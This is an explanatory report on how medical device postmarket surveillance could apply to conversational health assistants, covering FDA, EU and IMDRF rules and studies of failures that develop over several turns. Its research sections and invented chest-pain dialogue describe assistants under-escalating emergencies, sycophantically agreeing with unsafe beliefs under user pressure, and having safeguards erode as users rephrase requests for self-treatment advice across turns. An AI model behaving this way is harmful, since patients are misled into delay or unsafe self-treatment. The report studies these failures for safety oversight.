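# What medical device postmarket surveillance could require of conversational health assistants

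## How software medical devices are watched after they go on sale

Postmarket surveillance is the systematic collection and use of information about a medical device's safety and performance after it goes on sale. The manufacturer does most of this work, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises it. Vigilance is the part of surveillance in which the manufacturer reports individual harmful events to the regulator, along with anything it does to correct the product. Regulators first applied these duties to physical products such as pacemakers and infusion pumps, and later extended them to software.

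Conversational health assistants are among the newest candidates for postmarket surveillance. The term covers any AI system that answers a person's health questions in dialogue, including assistants built for patients and general-purpose assistants that people ask medical questions. Whether surveillance duties apply to either kind depends first on how the law defines a medical device.

### Devices, software and manufacturers

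Many regulators use the definitions in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of device regulators from around the world. Regulators usually call the document N10, after its document number. It defines a medical device as an article, which can be software, that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, and that does not work mainly in the way a drug does. Software as a medical device is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. A phone app that estimates a person's risk of stroke would qualify, but the code that drives an insulin pump would not.

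Intended use is therefore decisive. The IMDRF defines it as the manufacturer's objective intent, as shown in specifications, instructions and other information from the manufacturer, and adds that sales and marketing material can count as evidence. The same language model could be a device in one product and not in another, because two companies make different claims for it. (US and EU law apply their own tests, which differ in detail.)

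N10 defines the manufacturer as whoever is responsible for designing or making the device and offers it under their own name. The manufacturer has ultimate legal responsibility, including the duty to report adverse events and notify regulators of corrective actions. Most health assistants are built on a foundation model, a large general model that often comes from another company. The FDA observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for one of its advisory committees, that developers typically do not create foundation models for a single product or intend them as devices. So the company with the surveillance duties may not control the model that writes the replies.

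There is little practical experience with generative AI devices to draw on. In *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for the US Congress, put the number of AI-enabled devices with FDA marketing authorization at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, none of them appeared to use generative AI. In March, the FDA had given one patient-facing generative product, from the company RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which does not permit its sale.

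### Why testing before sale misses faults

Some faults are too rare for a test to catch. Suppose an assistant gives dangerously wrong advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A manufacturer that tries it on 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure, since 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905. If the public holds a million conversations a month with the assistant, about 100 of them will include dangerously wrong advice. Free text also makes it harder to build a representative test. As the FDA noted, a chatbot may have to respond to a combination of symptoms, laboratory values and circumstances that never came up during development.

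Other faults develop only after testing. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), known as N93, describes several. One is drift, in which a model's performance declines, although nobody has altered it, because the patients, the medical practice around it or the way people use it have changed. Performance can also fall because a supplier changed the general-purpose model underneath the product. Users may also come to trust the software over their own judgement, and the IMDRF warns that this risk may take time to develop and may not show up in testing or early use.

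Generative systems are also harder to measure because they can give different answers to the same question. A reply that differs from the one in the premarket file is not necessarily better or worse, so the manufacturer has to distinguish ordinary variation from real decline. The US review system is not well suited to such products. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an evaluation at one point in time, based on the expectation that the device will stay largely the same afterward.

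### The surveillance cycle

A company might sell a symptom-checking assistant to the public. A user describes what is wrong, and the assistant asks questions and then recommends home care, a doctor's appointment or the emergency department.

Surveillance begins with collecting information about how a device performs in use. Complaints are the traditional source, and the IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), or N88, includes giving users a way to raise concerns with the manufacturer. It also calls for deployed models to be capable of being monitored in real use, at a level that matches the risk. The IMDRF's N93 suggests that a manufacturer might log inputs, outputs, timestamps, user interactions and the model version for this purpose.

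Suppose the assistant tells a user to rest at home, but the user is having a heart attack. If the manufacturer learns of this, it must decide whether the event meets the legal threshold for a report to the regulator. Thresholds and deadlines vary between jurisdictions. The report is useful partly because it can be combined with others, since a single case rarely shows whether the product has a general fault.

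Signal detection means looking for patterns in the data, called signals, that suggest a new or growing risk and call for investigation. The IMDRF's draft advises manufacturers to choose performance indicators and trigger points in advance and, where feasible, to break the results down by patient group. For a symptom checker, one trigger might be a sustained rise in the share of users with chest pain whom it advises to stay at home. Another might be a gap between men and women on the same measure.

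The manufacturer then has to investigate whether the pattern is real and what is causing it. If the supplier replaced the foundation model in March and complaints began that month, the manufacturer may never find the connection unless it logged model versions. The draft also calls for infrastructure that can distinguish a failure of the AI model from a failure in the software around it.

To correct a problem, the manufacturer can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model, rewrite warnings or withdraw the product. Software is easier to replace than an implant, at least when it runs on the manufacturer's own servers. Replacing copies on users' phones is harder. In *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, the IMDRF notes that app stores are not regulated everywhere, and that responsibilities in a recall can be unclear when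 the manufacturer does not control the distribution channel. After any change, the manufacturer has to monitor the changed product.

### Who can make a manufacturer do this

In the United States, the FDA enforces the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Review before sale depends on the class, but according to the Congressional Research Service, "general controls" apply to all three, including adverse event reporting and a regulated quality management system. Even a low-risk device that needed little or no review before sale still has reporting requirements. The FDA also publishes guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. Whether current law gives the agency enough power over AI products after deployment is disputed. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on any changes it would need, while some stakeholders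 say existing authority is adequate.

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (EU MDR), applies directly in every member state and requires each manufacturer to run a postmarket surveillance system in proportion to the device's risk. No single EU agency has the same role as the FDA. Notified bodies, which are independent organizations designated by member states, assess devices above the lowest risk class and audit their manufacturers. National authorities receive reports of serious incidents and can restrict a product or order its withdrawal from the market.

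The IMDRF has no such powers. Its documents offer regulators common principles, and *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), known as N41, states, "They are not regulations." They become legally binding only when a regulator adopts them. European authorities, for example, require the IMDRF's problem codes in serious incident reports, according to the consultancy Casus Consulting.

Members rate their own progress in an implementation report, which the IMDRF (2026) last issued on 1 September. The EU lists itself as fully implementing N10, N41, N81, N88 and N12, the risk framework described below. The United States gives itself the same ratings, except that it lists N12 as partly implemented. These ratings need some caution, because the United States is still listed as implementing N41 even though the FDA withdrew the related guidance in January 2026. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026),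 by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reported the withdrawal of that guidance, which covered clinical evaluation of software. *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, explained that the FDA had adopted the principles of N41 through it.

### The IMDRF's framework for software

The best-known part of the framework is a grid for sorting software by risk, from the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), or N12. The grid's two axes are the state of the patient's condition and the significance of the software's information to the healthcare decision. Information that "treats or diagnoses" leads to immediate or near-term action, information that "drives" clinical management guides the next test or treatment, and information that "informs" sets out options or background without calling for immediate or near-term action. The highest-impact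 category in the grid is Category IV.

| What the information does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | I | I | II |
| Drives | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

The symptom checker does triage, which the IMDRF lists under driving clinical management. Suppose its maker offers it for "serious" conditions, roughly those that progress moderately, are often curable and do not normally need treatment within a critical time. The grid then puts it in Category II. But under a note in the document, a serious situation should count as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialized professionals. A patient using the symptom checker alone at home fits that description, so it moves up to Category III.

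Small changes in the maker's claims would change the assistant's category again. It would be in Category IV if the company said it diagnoses these conditions, and in Category II if the company said it only informs users about their options. The model and even the conversations could be identical in all three cases. The grid is not a legal classification, and the IMDRF says regulators would have to do further work to align their own rules with it.

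The IMDRF's risk categories fit dialogue imperfectly. A user may begin by asking what causes heartburn, which is a request for information, and ten messages later ask whether to call an ambulance. The IMDRF puts a product that covers several conditions in the highest category that applies, and the cautious course would be to do the same for an assistant that gives several kinds of advice.

N81 supplements the grid with a fuller description of the product. It covers who the users are, where they use the software, how early in their care the output arrives, how independently the software acts and how it changes. Its examples of input include patients' conversations. Software on its own may pose no physical hazard, so the IMDRF directs attention to late, inappropriate or wrong information, and to indirect as well as direct harm. For a symptom checker, one example is under-escalation, which means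 failing to send a person to care as urgent as their condition needs.

Clinical evaluation, the subject of N41, assesses whether the product works medically, and the IMDRF divides it into three parts. The software's output must have a sound scientific link to the condition it addresses, the software must process its inputs accurately and reliably, and using the output must achieve the intended purpose in the intended population in actual care. A company can do much of the first two before launch. The third is harder for a symptom checker because it depends on whether people understand the advice and follow it. The IMDRF treats evaluation as a process that continues after sale and encourages manufacturers to monitor the software through its network connection.

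N88 adds ten principles for machine learning. Two cover user concerns and monitoring, and another is that manufacturers should assess the human and the AI as a team. N88 also acknowledges that foundation models may be outside the device maker's control, and that methods for measuring the errors of generative models are still maturing.

Two newer texts extend the framework further into a product's time on the market. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which the IMDRF published in final form on 6 August, covers plans that let a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission each time. The other is the N93 draft, on which the IMDRF's consultation closed on 11 July 2026. For generative devices, N93 suggests collecting interaction logs and prompt and response histories, with privacy safeguards, and sending risky exchanges for manual review.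 Of all these documents, it comes closest to describing surveillance of conversations. However, it says only that such measures "may be helpful", and the IMDRF states that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance.

### What the system was built to see

Device surveillance developed around discrete faults in identifiable products, with professionals present to notice and report them. The IMDRF observed in 2014 that existing rules for device software focused on concerns such as physical harm, the transfer of energy or substances to the body, and invasiveness. When an infusion pump delivers the wrong dose on a hospital ward, a nurse can see that something has happened, the pump carries a maker's name and serial number, and US rules require the hospital to report a resulting death or serious injury. N93 allows for use at home, but its example of a warning sign still comes from the clinic,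 where doctors keep overriding the software's output.

A patient at home who waits a day on an assistant's advice and then goes to hospital may never mention the assistant, and the doctor has no particular reason to ask. The advice may have sounded reasonable, with nothing to mark it as a malfunction. In that case neither the patient nor the hospital files a complaint, and the manufacturer's only evidence of the failure is the conversation log, if it kept one and can identify that conversation.

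## How health conversations go wrong over several turns

A manufacturer that keeps conversation logs still has to know what a failure looks like in them. A reply that recommends a fatal dose of a drug is easy to recognize. A multi-turn failure is harder, because it shows in the course of a conversation and may not be visible in any single reply. (A turn is one message from the user together with the assistant's reply.)

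### An invented conversation

In this invented example, a 58-year-old asks a health assistant what helps with indigestion. The assistant says acid reflux is a common cause and asks about meals. At turn 2, the user mentions late dinners and a lot of coffee, and the assistant suggests cutting down on both. The user then asks whether antacids are safe with blood pressure tablets, and the assistant recommends leaving a gap between the two and checking with a pharmacist. At turn 4, it explains why raising the head of the bed can help.

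At turn 5 the user adds that their chest has felt tight on the stairs this week. The assistant replies that reflux can cause chest discomfort, that exertion soon after a meal can make it worse, and that the user should mention it to a doctor. Turns 6 and 7 are about which foods to avoid. At turn 8 the user asks for reassurance that this is only acid. The assistant answers that the symptoms fit reflux and that a routine appointment would be a sensible precaution. The next three turns cover how to book the appointment, what to ask the doctor and how quickly antacids work.

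At turn 12 the user says their left arm aches, perhaps from carrying shopping. The assistant replies that heavy bags often strain a muscle. It advises an antacid before bed and tells the user to keep the routine appointment, but the user has a heart attack that night.

Most of these replies look acceptable on their own. Reflux is a common cause of indigestion, the advice about coffee is standard, and an arm may well ache after carrying shopping. A strict reviewer would fault the reply at turn 5, because tightness on exertion can mean the heart isn't getting enough blood, and the assistant should have asked whether the tightness eased with rest. But that reply did tell the user to mention the tightness to a doctor.

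A 58-year-old who takes blood pressure tablets, has had chest tightness on the stairs and now has an aching left arm needs emergency care. The assistant had all of this information by turn 12 but still recommended a routine appointment, which is under-escalation. Whether the manufacturer would have to report the failure and how anyone would find it in the logs are separate questions.

### Six kinds of failure

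The invented conversation combines an early wrong guess, scattered symptoms and growing reassurance. Surveillance of health assistants would have to cover at least three other kinds of failure.

| Failure | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Early wrong guess | The assistant settles on an explanation before it has enough facts, and later replies build on it. |
| Scattered symptoms | The user reveals symptoms piecemeal, and the assistant answers each one without combining them. |
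| Growing reassurance | The user pushes back or asks for comfort, and the advice becomes less cautious. |
| Drift into instruction | General information turns, one question at a time, into directions for treating a particular person. |
| Weakening safeguards | A protection that works early on, such as referral to a crisis line, stops working after many messages. |
| Reinforcement of delusional or suicidal thinking | The assistant goes along with a dangerous belief or intention, and the user returns to it with more conviction. |

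### Errors that need only one message

Assistants also misjudge urgency when they receive all the facts at once, and those errors are a baseline for judging the effect of conversation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 60 written cases in 16 versions each, or 960 prompts. Every prompt asked for one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department, and there were no follow-up turns.

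ChatGPT Health under-escalated 33 of the 64 emergency prompts (52%), but those prompts covered only two clinical scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health under-escalated none of 128 prompts. It seems to have recognized textbook emergencies but missed those whose urgency depends on how the illness is developing. Its explanations in the asthma case included a rising carbon dioxide level, an early sign of failing breathing, but dismissed it as not proving immediate danger.

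The researchers also tested the effect of other people's opinions. When a prompt mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Of the 32 recommendations that shifted after such a remark, 30 stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable. The remark had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

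More recent models had lower error rates on a different set of cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-escalated 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. For high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. More recent models therefore still under-escalate, even on written test questions. Because the cases differ, these results do not show that ChatGPT-5.5 is safer than ChatGPT Health was.

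### Scattered symptoms and early guesses

The best-known experiment on piecemeal information used non-medical tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving school arithmetic problems, into fragments. A second model played the user and revealed at most one fragment per turn. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full task at the start. When all the fragments were in one message, performance stayed at about 95% of its original level, so the loss came from spreading the information over turns and not from rewording it.

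The models could mostly still do the tasks, but their performance became erratic. Scores in the best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the best and worst runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues identified several causes. The models gave complete answers too early, filling in missing information with assumptions, and then relied on those answers even when they were wrong. They also gave most weight to the first and last turns. In the invented conversation, reflux appears in the first reply, while the tightness on the stairs comes up in the middle, where a model with this weakness would be most likely to neglect it.

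The 39% figure is dated, since the models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The cause of the loss is also disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misread what the user wants rather than lack the underlying ability, and reports a method that significantly reduces the loss.

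Real people do reveal medical facts in pieces. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomized trial from 2024 in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail.

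When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Part of the gap in naming conditions arose because users often left a relevant condition out of their final answer, even though all three models mentioned one in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more. These models are now old and the percentages will have changed, but people's tendency to leave out symptoms they do not know are important is less likely to have changed.

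It is harder to show that an early wrong guess causes the later errors. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) asked five models the patients' questions, in order, from 238 threads on a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients. A model graded each reply against the physicians' answers. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on third questions. After a wrong reply, GPT-5's next reply was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one.

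Munnangi and Savage conclude that the later questions are simply harder, because a further test suggests that earlier errors don't explain this pattern. They replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' own answers, which should have removed the effect of any early mistake. GPT-5's score on third questions fell further, to 50.0. Of the five models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount, 3.6 points. A model can give two wrong replies in a row because a case is difficult, even if the first doesn't affect the second.

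The simulations by Laban and colleagues support the idea that an early wrong guess can lead to bad advice later in a conversation, but the evidence from real patient questions supports it only weakly. An investigator who finds a wrong guess at turn 1 and bad advice at turn 12 should therefore be slow to assume that one led to the other.

### Reassurance under pressure

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. One suspected cause is training on human feedback, which can reward a pleasing answer over an accurate one.

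In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) measured how often models agree with unsafe medical beliefs when a user keeps pressing them. They wrote 600 five-turn dialogues in which the user holds such a belief, for example that a worrying symptom can wait. The user states the belief, then appeals to personal experience, to friends and family, and to something they have read or watched, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, 5.9% of replies agreed with the unsafe belief at the first turn and 58.5% at the second. The share fell to 39.0% at the third turn, although many of the remaining replies were noncommittal, and reached 75.7% at the fifth. Models performed worst on symptom triage, one of the three areas tested.

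Most of the models were small or openly downloadable, so the averages probably overstate the problem for leading commercial assistants. GPT-5.4 Mini did best but still agreed with the unsafe belief at least once in half of its conversations. The grader also counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief while including warnings. Explicit instructions not to be sycophantic lowered the average rate of unsafe agreement from about 58% to 44%.

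The size of the jump at the second turn matters more for surveillance than the final percentage, because many patients will mention that they have had the same thing before and it was fine, but few will argue through five rounds.

A user can also mislead a model without arguing, by suggesting a different diagnosis. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with multiple-choice clinical questions and 17 models. Each model first chose between two answers. Every later turn added a new wrong suggestion, and the model had to keep its answer or switch. On a set of difficult cases from medical journals, when GPT-5.2's first answer was a correct diagnosis, its accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points lower than when it saw all the options at once. When the correct response was "none of the above", its accuracy was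 29.5 points lower.

That difference matters for symptom checking, where the safest answer is often that nobody can tell without an examination. Models gave up that position too easily. In a related test, models that had rejected every option so far switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, so the switching did not reflect better judgement.

### From information to instruction

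Asking which antibiotic doctors normally use for a dental abscess is a request for general information, but it means something different when the person has just written that their face is swelling and that they plan to treat it themselves.

For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) built 500 three-turn conversations. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to self-treat and asks for medication advice. In the next two, the user seeks the same advice in other ways, such as by asking an educational or hypothetical question or asking what other patients take. Jamil and Schmitt counted a reply as unsafe if it recommended or confirmed a drug, gave a dose, proposed a usable alternative or helped the user obtain the medicine.

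Across eight models, 26.4% of replies were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe. Results for individual models varied widely:

| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Safe at first, unsafe later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
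| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 96.2% |

First-turn results did not reliably predict later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but a far larger share of its conversations with a safe first reply later produced an unsafe one. When the first reply was safe, asking what other people take led to an unsafe second reply 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for openly asking how to get the medicine. A safeguard that looks for suspicious wording in the latest message would miss most of these failures, because the user's intent appears in an earlier message.

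The definition of "unsafe" is strict. A reply that names the usual antibiotic and urges the user to see a dentist today counts as unsafe, although some clinicians might consider it reasonable. The researchers also used the models without the extra instructions and tools of a finished product. But physicians found a higher rate of unsafe conversations than the automated grader did. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations and found at least one unsafe reply in 70.5% of them, while the grader had flagged 66.0%.

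### Long conversations and people in crisis

The experiments above last for a few turns, but some users talk to an assistant for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against those safeguards.

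An assistant can reinforce delusional thinking without any such rule. OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. An assistant may take this for play and explore the idea with curiosity, which encourages the user to continue. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o, an earlier model, sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

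OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an idea of how many people this could affect. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap somewhat and amount to about 700 and 1,500 people per million weekly users. The figures count people who appeared to be in difficulty, whether or not they received a harmful reply, and OpenAI warned that they could change substantially as its methods improved.

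Irrelevant information can also keep a safeguard from triggering. One of the ChatGPT Health test cases involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and history. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none of them. These tests used single messages, but a long conversation contains much more unrelated material that could have a similar effect.

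OpenAI has reported considerable progress. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Clinicians who reviewed replies in difficult self-harm and suicide conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. (Even experts do not always agree on what a good answer is: in these reviews their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%.)

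OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a change aimed at risk that builds up over time. ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs and use them in later conversations. This helps when a user expresses intent in one chat and makes an innocent-looking request in another, a link that a full transcript of either chat would not show. In internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company's updates improved safe responses by 50%. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so it does not show how many unsafe responses remain. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, and would not have helped the user with chest pain.

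OpenAI made these measurements of its own product while facing lawsuits on the subject. The company says a court has brought together a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single proceeding in California. OpenAI is also developing tests that simulate extended mental health conversations.

### Where conversation helps

An assistant can also use the conversation to ask for missing information. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from recommending too much care less often. ChatGPT Health did this in 95.3% of nonurgent cases without the extra information and in 34.4% with it. The extra information did not help with emergencies. Few people have laboratory results at home, but many could take their temperature or say whether their pain eases with rest.

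A model's own earlier replies can also be useful. In the test with real patient threads, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 all scored higher when they could see their own previous answers than when they saw the physicians'. Users also sometimes correct the assistant. Bean and colleagues saw participants with no medical training steer a conversation away from the model's mistakes.

Without an assistant, people often search the web or get no advice. In the randomized trial, people with assistants chose the right level of care about as often as people without them. That is a poor result for a medical product, but it doesn't show that the assistants made those decisions worse. Better models may have improved the assistants' relative results since then.

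### How risk adds up over a conversation

If every turn carries the same small, independent risk *p* of a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a risk of 0.1% per turn, that chance is about 3% over 30 turns and about 9.5% over 100. A manufacturer could therefore find that 99.9% of replies are safe even though about one in 34 conversations of 30 turns contains a dangerous reply.

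The risk of a dangerous reply probably changes from turn to turn. It may rise as safeguards weaken, the user becomes more insistent or the questions get harder. If it were 0.1% per turn for the first 15 turns and 0.5% for the next 15, the chance of at least one dangerous reply would be about 8.6%, almost three times what it would be if the risk stayed at 0.1%. The risk can also fall. In the self-treatment experiment, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply returned to a safe one at the third turn, although the user had already received the unsafe advice.

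Unsafe replies also cluster in certain conversations. GPT-5.4's unsafe rates in Jamil and Schmitt's three turns were 20.4%, 65.8% and 56.0%. If the turns were independent, 88% of its conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply, but only 74.2% did.

This concentration affects how many people receive a dangerous reply. At an average risk of 0.1% per turn, 1,000 conversations of 30 turns contain about 30 dangerous replies. These could reach 30 different people, or 10 people could receive three each. The error rate per reply is the same in both cases, so a manufacturer has to count affected conversations as well as dangerous replies.

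The formula also assumes that each failure occurs within a single reply. A reviewer who graded the invented chest-pain conversation one reply at a time, without seeing the earlier messages, might mark only turn 5 as doubtful and pass the advice at turn 12.

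## Deciding whether an assistant is a medical device, and whose

The company behind the assistant in the chest-pain conversation has surveillance duties only if the assistant is a medical device and the company is its manufacturer. The conversation alone is not enough to establish either point.

### Intended use in the United States

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk products, explains how the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device in its section 201(h). A device is an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Congress has excluded some software functions under section 520(o), so the US test is first whether the software has an intended medical use and then whether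 an exclusion applies.

As in the IMDRF's definition, the intent is objective, so the FDA infers it from evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), that evidence can include labelling, advertising, anything the company's representatives say or write, the product's design, and the circumstances of its distribution. The company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that it doesn't label or advertise the product for can also count. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) added the words about design. The law firm Sidley's *Five ways FDA's new final rule on intended use* (2021) lists further possible evidence, including internal company documents, consumers' intent and claims that never reached the public.

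For a health assistant, the FDA might look at a launch presentation, the hidden instructions that tell the model to take a medical history, or an internal count of users who ask about symptoms.

Under the rule, if a device is already authorized or exempt from premarket notification, the company's knowledge that health care providers use it for something else is not enough on its own to prove that the company intends the new use. This protection does not extend to use by consumers or to products that never went through the device system, so it would be little help to a chatbot company.

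### The software exclusions

Congress created the exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, they cover software for administering a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and supporting clinical decisions.

The statute's exclusion for software that displays data covers general background about a laboratory test, but not interpretation of a person's own results. An assistant can explain what creatinine measures and stay within the exclusion, but it falls outside if it tells a user that their creatinine level suggests early kidney disease.

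The decision-support exclusion looks at first as if it might cover a health assistant. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information.
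3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The exclusion depends on a qualified person reviewing the software's output before it reaches the patient, and the third and fourth criteria both refer to a professional. A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against the guideline behind it and reject it, but the 58-year-old with chest tightness has no such training. The FDA says that functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose, which does not qualify for the exclusion because it is not for a professional and because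 the decision is urgent.

As a result, an output's regulatory status can depend on who reads it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a single diagnosis to a doctor, provided that other diagnoses are highly improbable and the doctor reviews the suggestion. That policy would not cover the same suggestion sent to a patient. Even when it is meant for professionals, a function that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains a device, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to check the prediction. A chest-pain triage tool for nurses would probably be a device for the same reason.

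Software that doesn't meet an exclusion is a device only if it has an intended medical use. One can therefore still argue about whether an assistant is making a recommendation or passing on general information.

### Wellness products and enforcement discretion

The FDA issued its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026, along with a version of the decision-support guidance that it replaced on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted that the agency had not sought public comment on the 6 January documents and called that unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the documents as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

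Under the FDA's general wellness policy, a product must be low risk and intended only for wellness. Its maker can claim that it helps with sleep, stress or fitness, or that a healthy habit it encourages "may help living well with" a condition such as type 2 diabetes. A claim to treat an anxiety disorder would take the product outside the policy. So would treatment guidance or prompts that recommend specific clinical action, even if they appear in the product's functions and not its advertising. The FDA mentions such guidance and prompts in a passage about products that measure the body, such as wearables, but the same reasoning would exclude an assistant that advises people whether to go to hospital.

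The policy matters for surveillance because the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with device rules, including those on device reporting. A sleep coach that gave harmful advice could meet the legal definition of a device without the FDA expecting a report. Being covered by the policy also does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

This is enforcement discretion, in which the agency chooses not to enforce requirements that may apply. Unlike a statutory exclusion, the FDA can reverse it without an act of Congress. An older FDA document, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, already extends it to some symptom checkers, including software that works through a checklist of symptoms and suggests possible conditions, and software that uses a questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility. The 2026 decision-support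 guidance keeps that policy in place for products aimed at patients. It is unclear whether the policy covers a language model that takes questions in any form and composes its own answers.

The FDA may be extending its discretion further. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a news summary from September, described a federal approach in which the safety of medical AI is demonstrated after it reaches patients.

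### The European test

Article 2 of the EU MDR counts software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. The same article defines "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material, and in the clinical evaluation. Unlike the US rules, this definition does not mention design, circumstances or known use.

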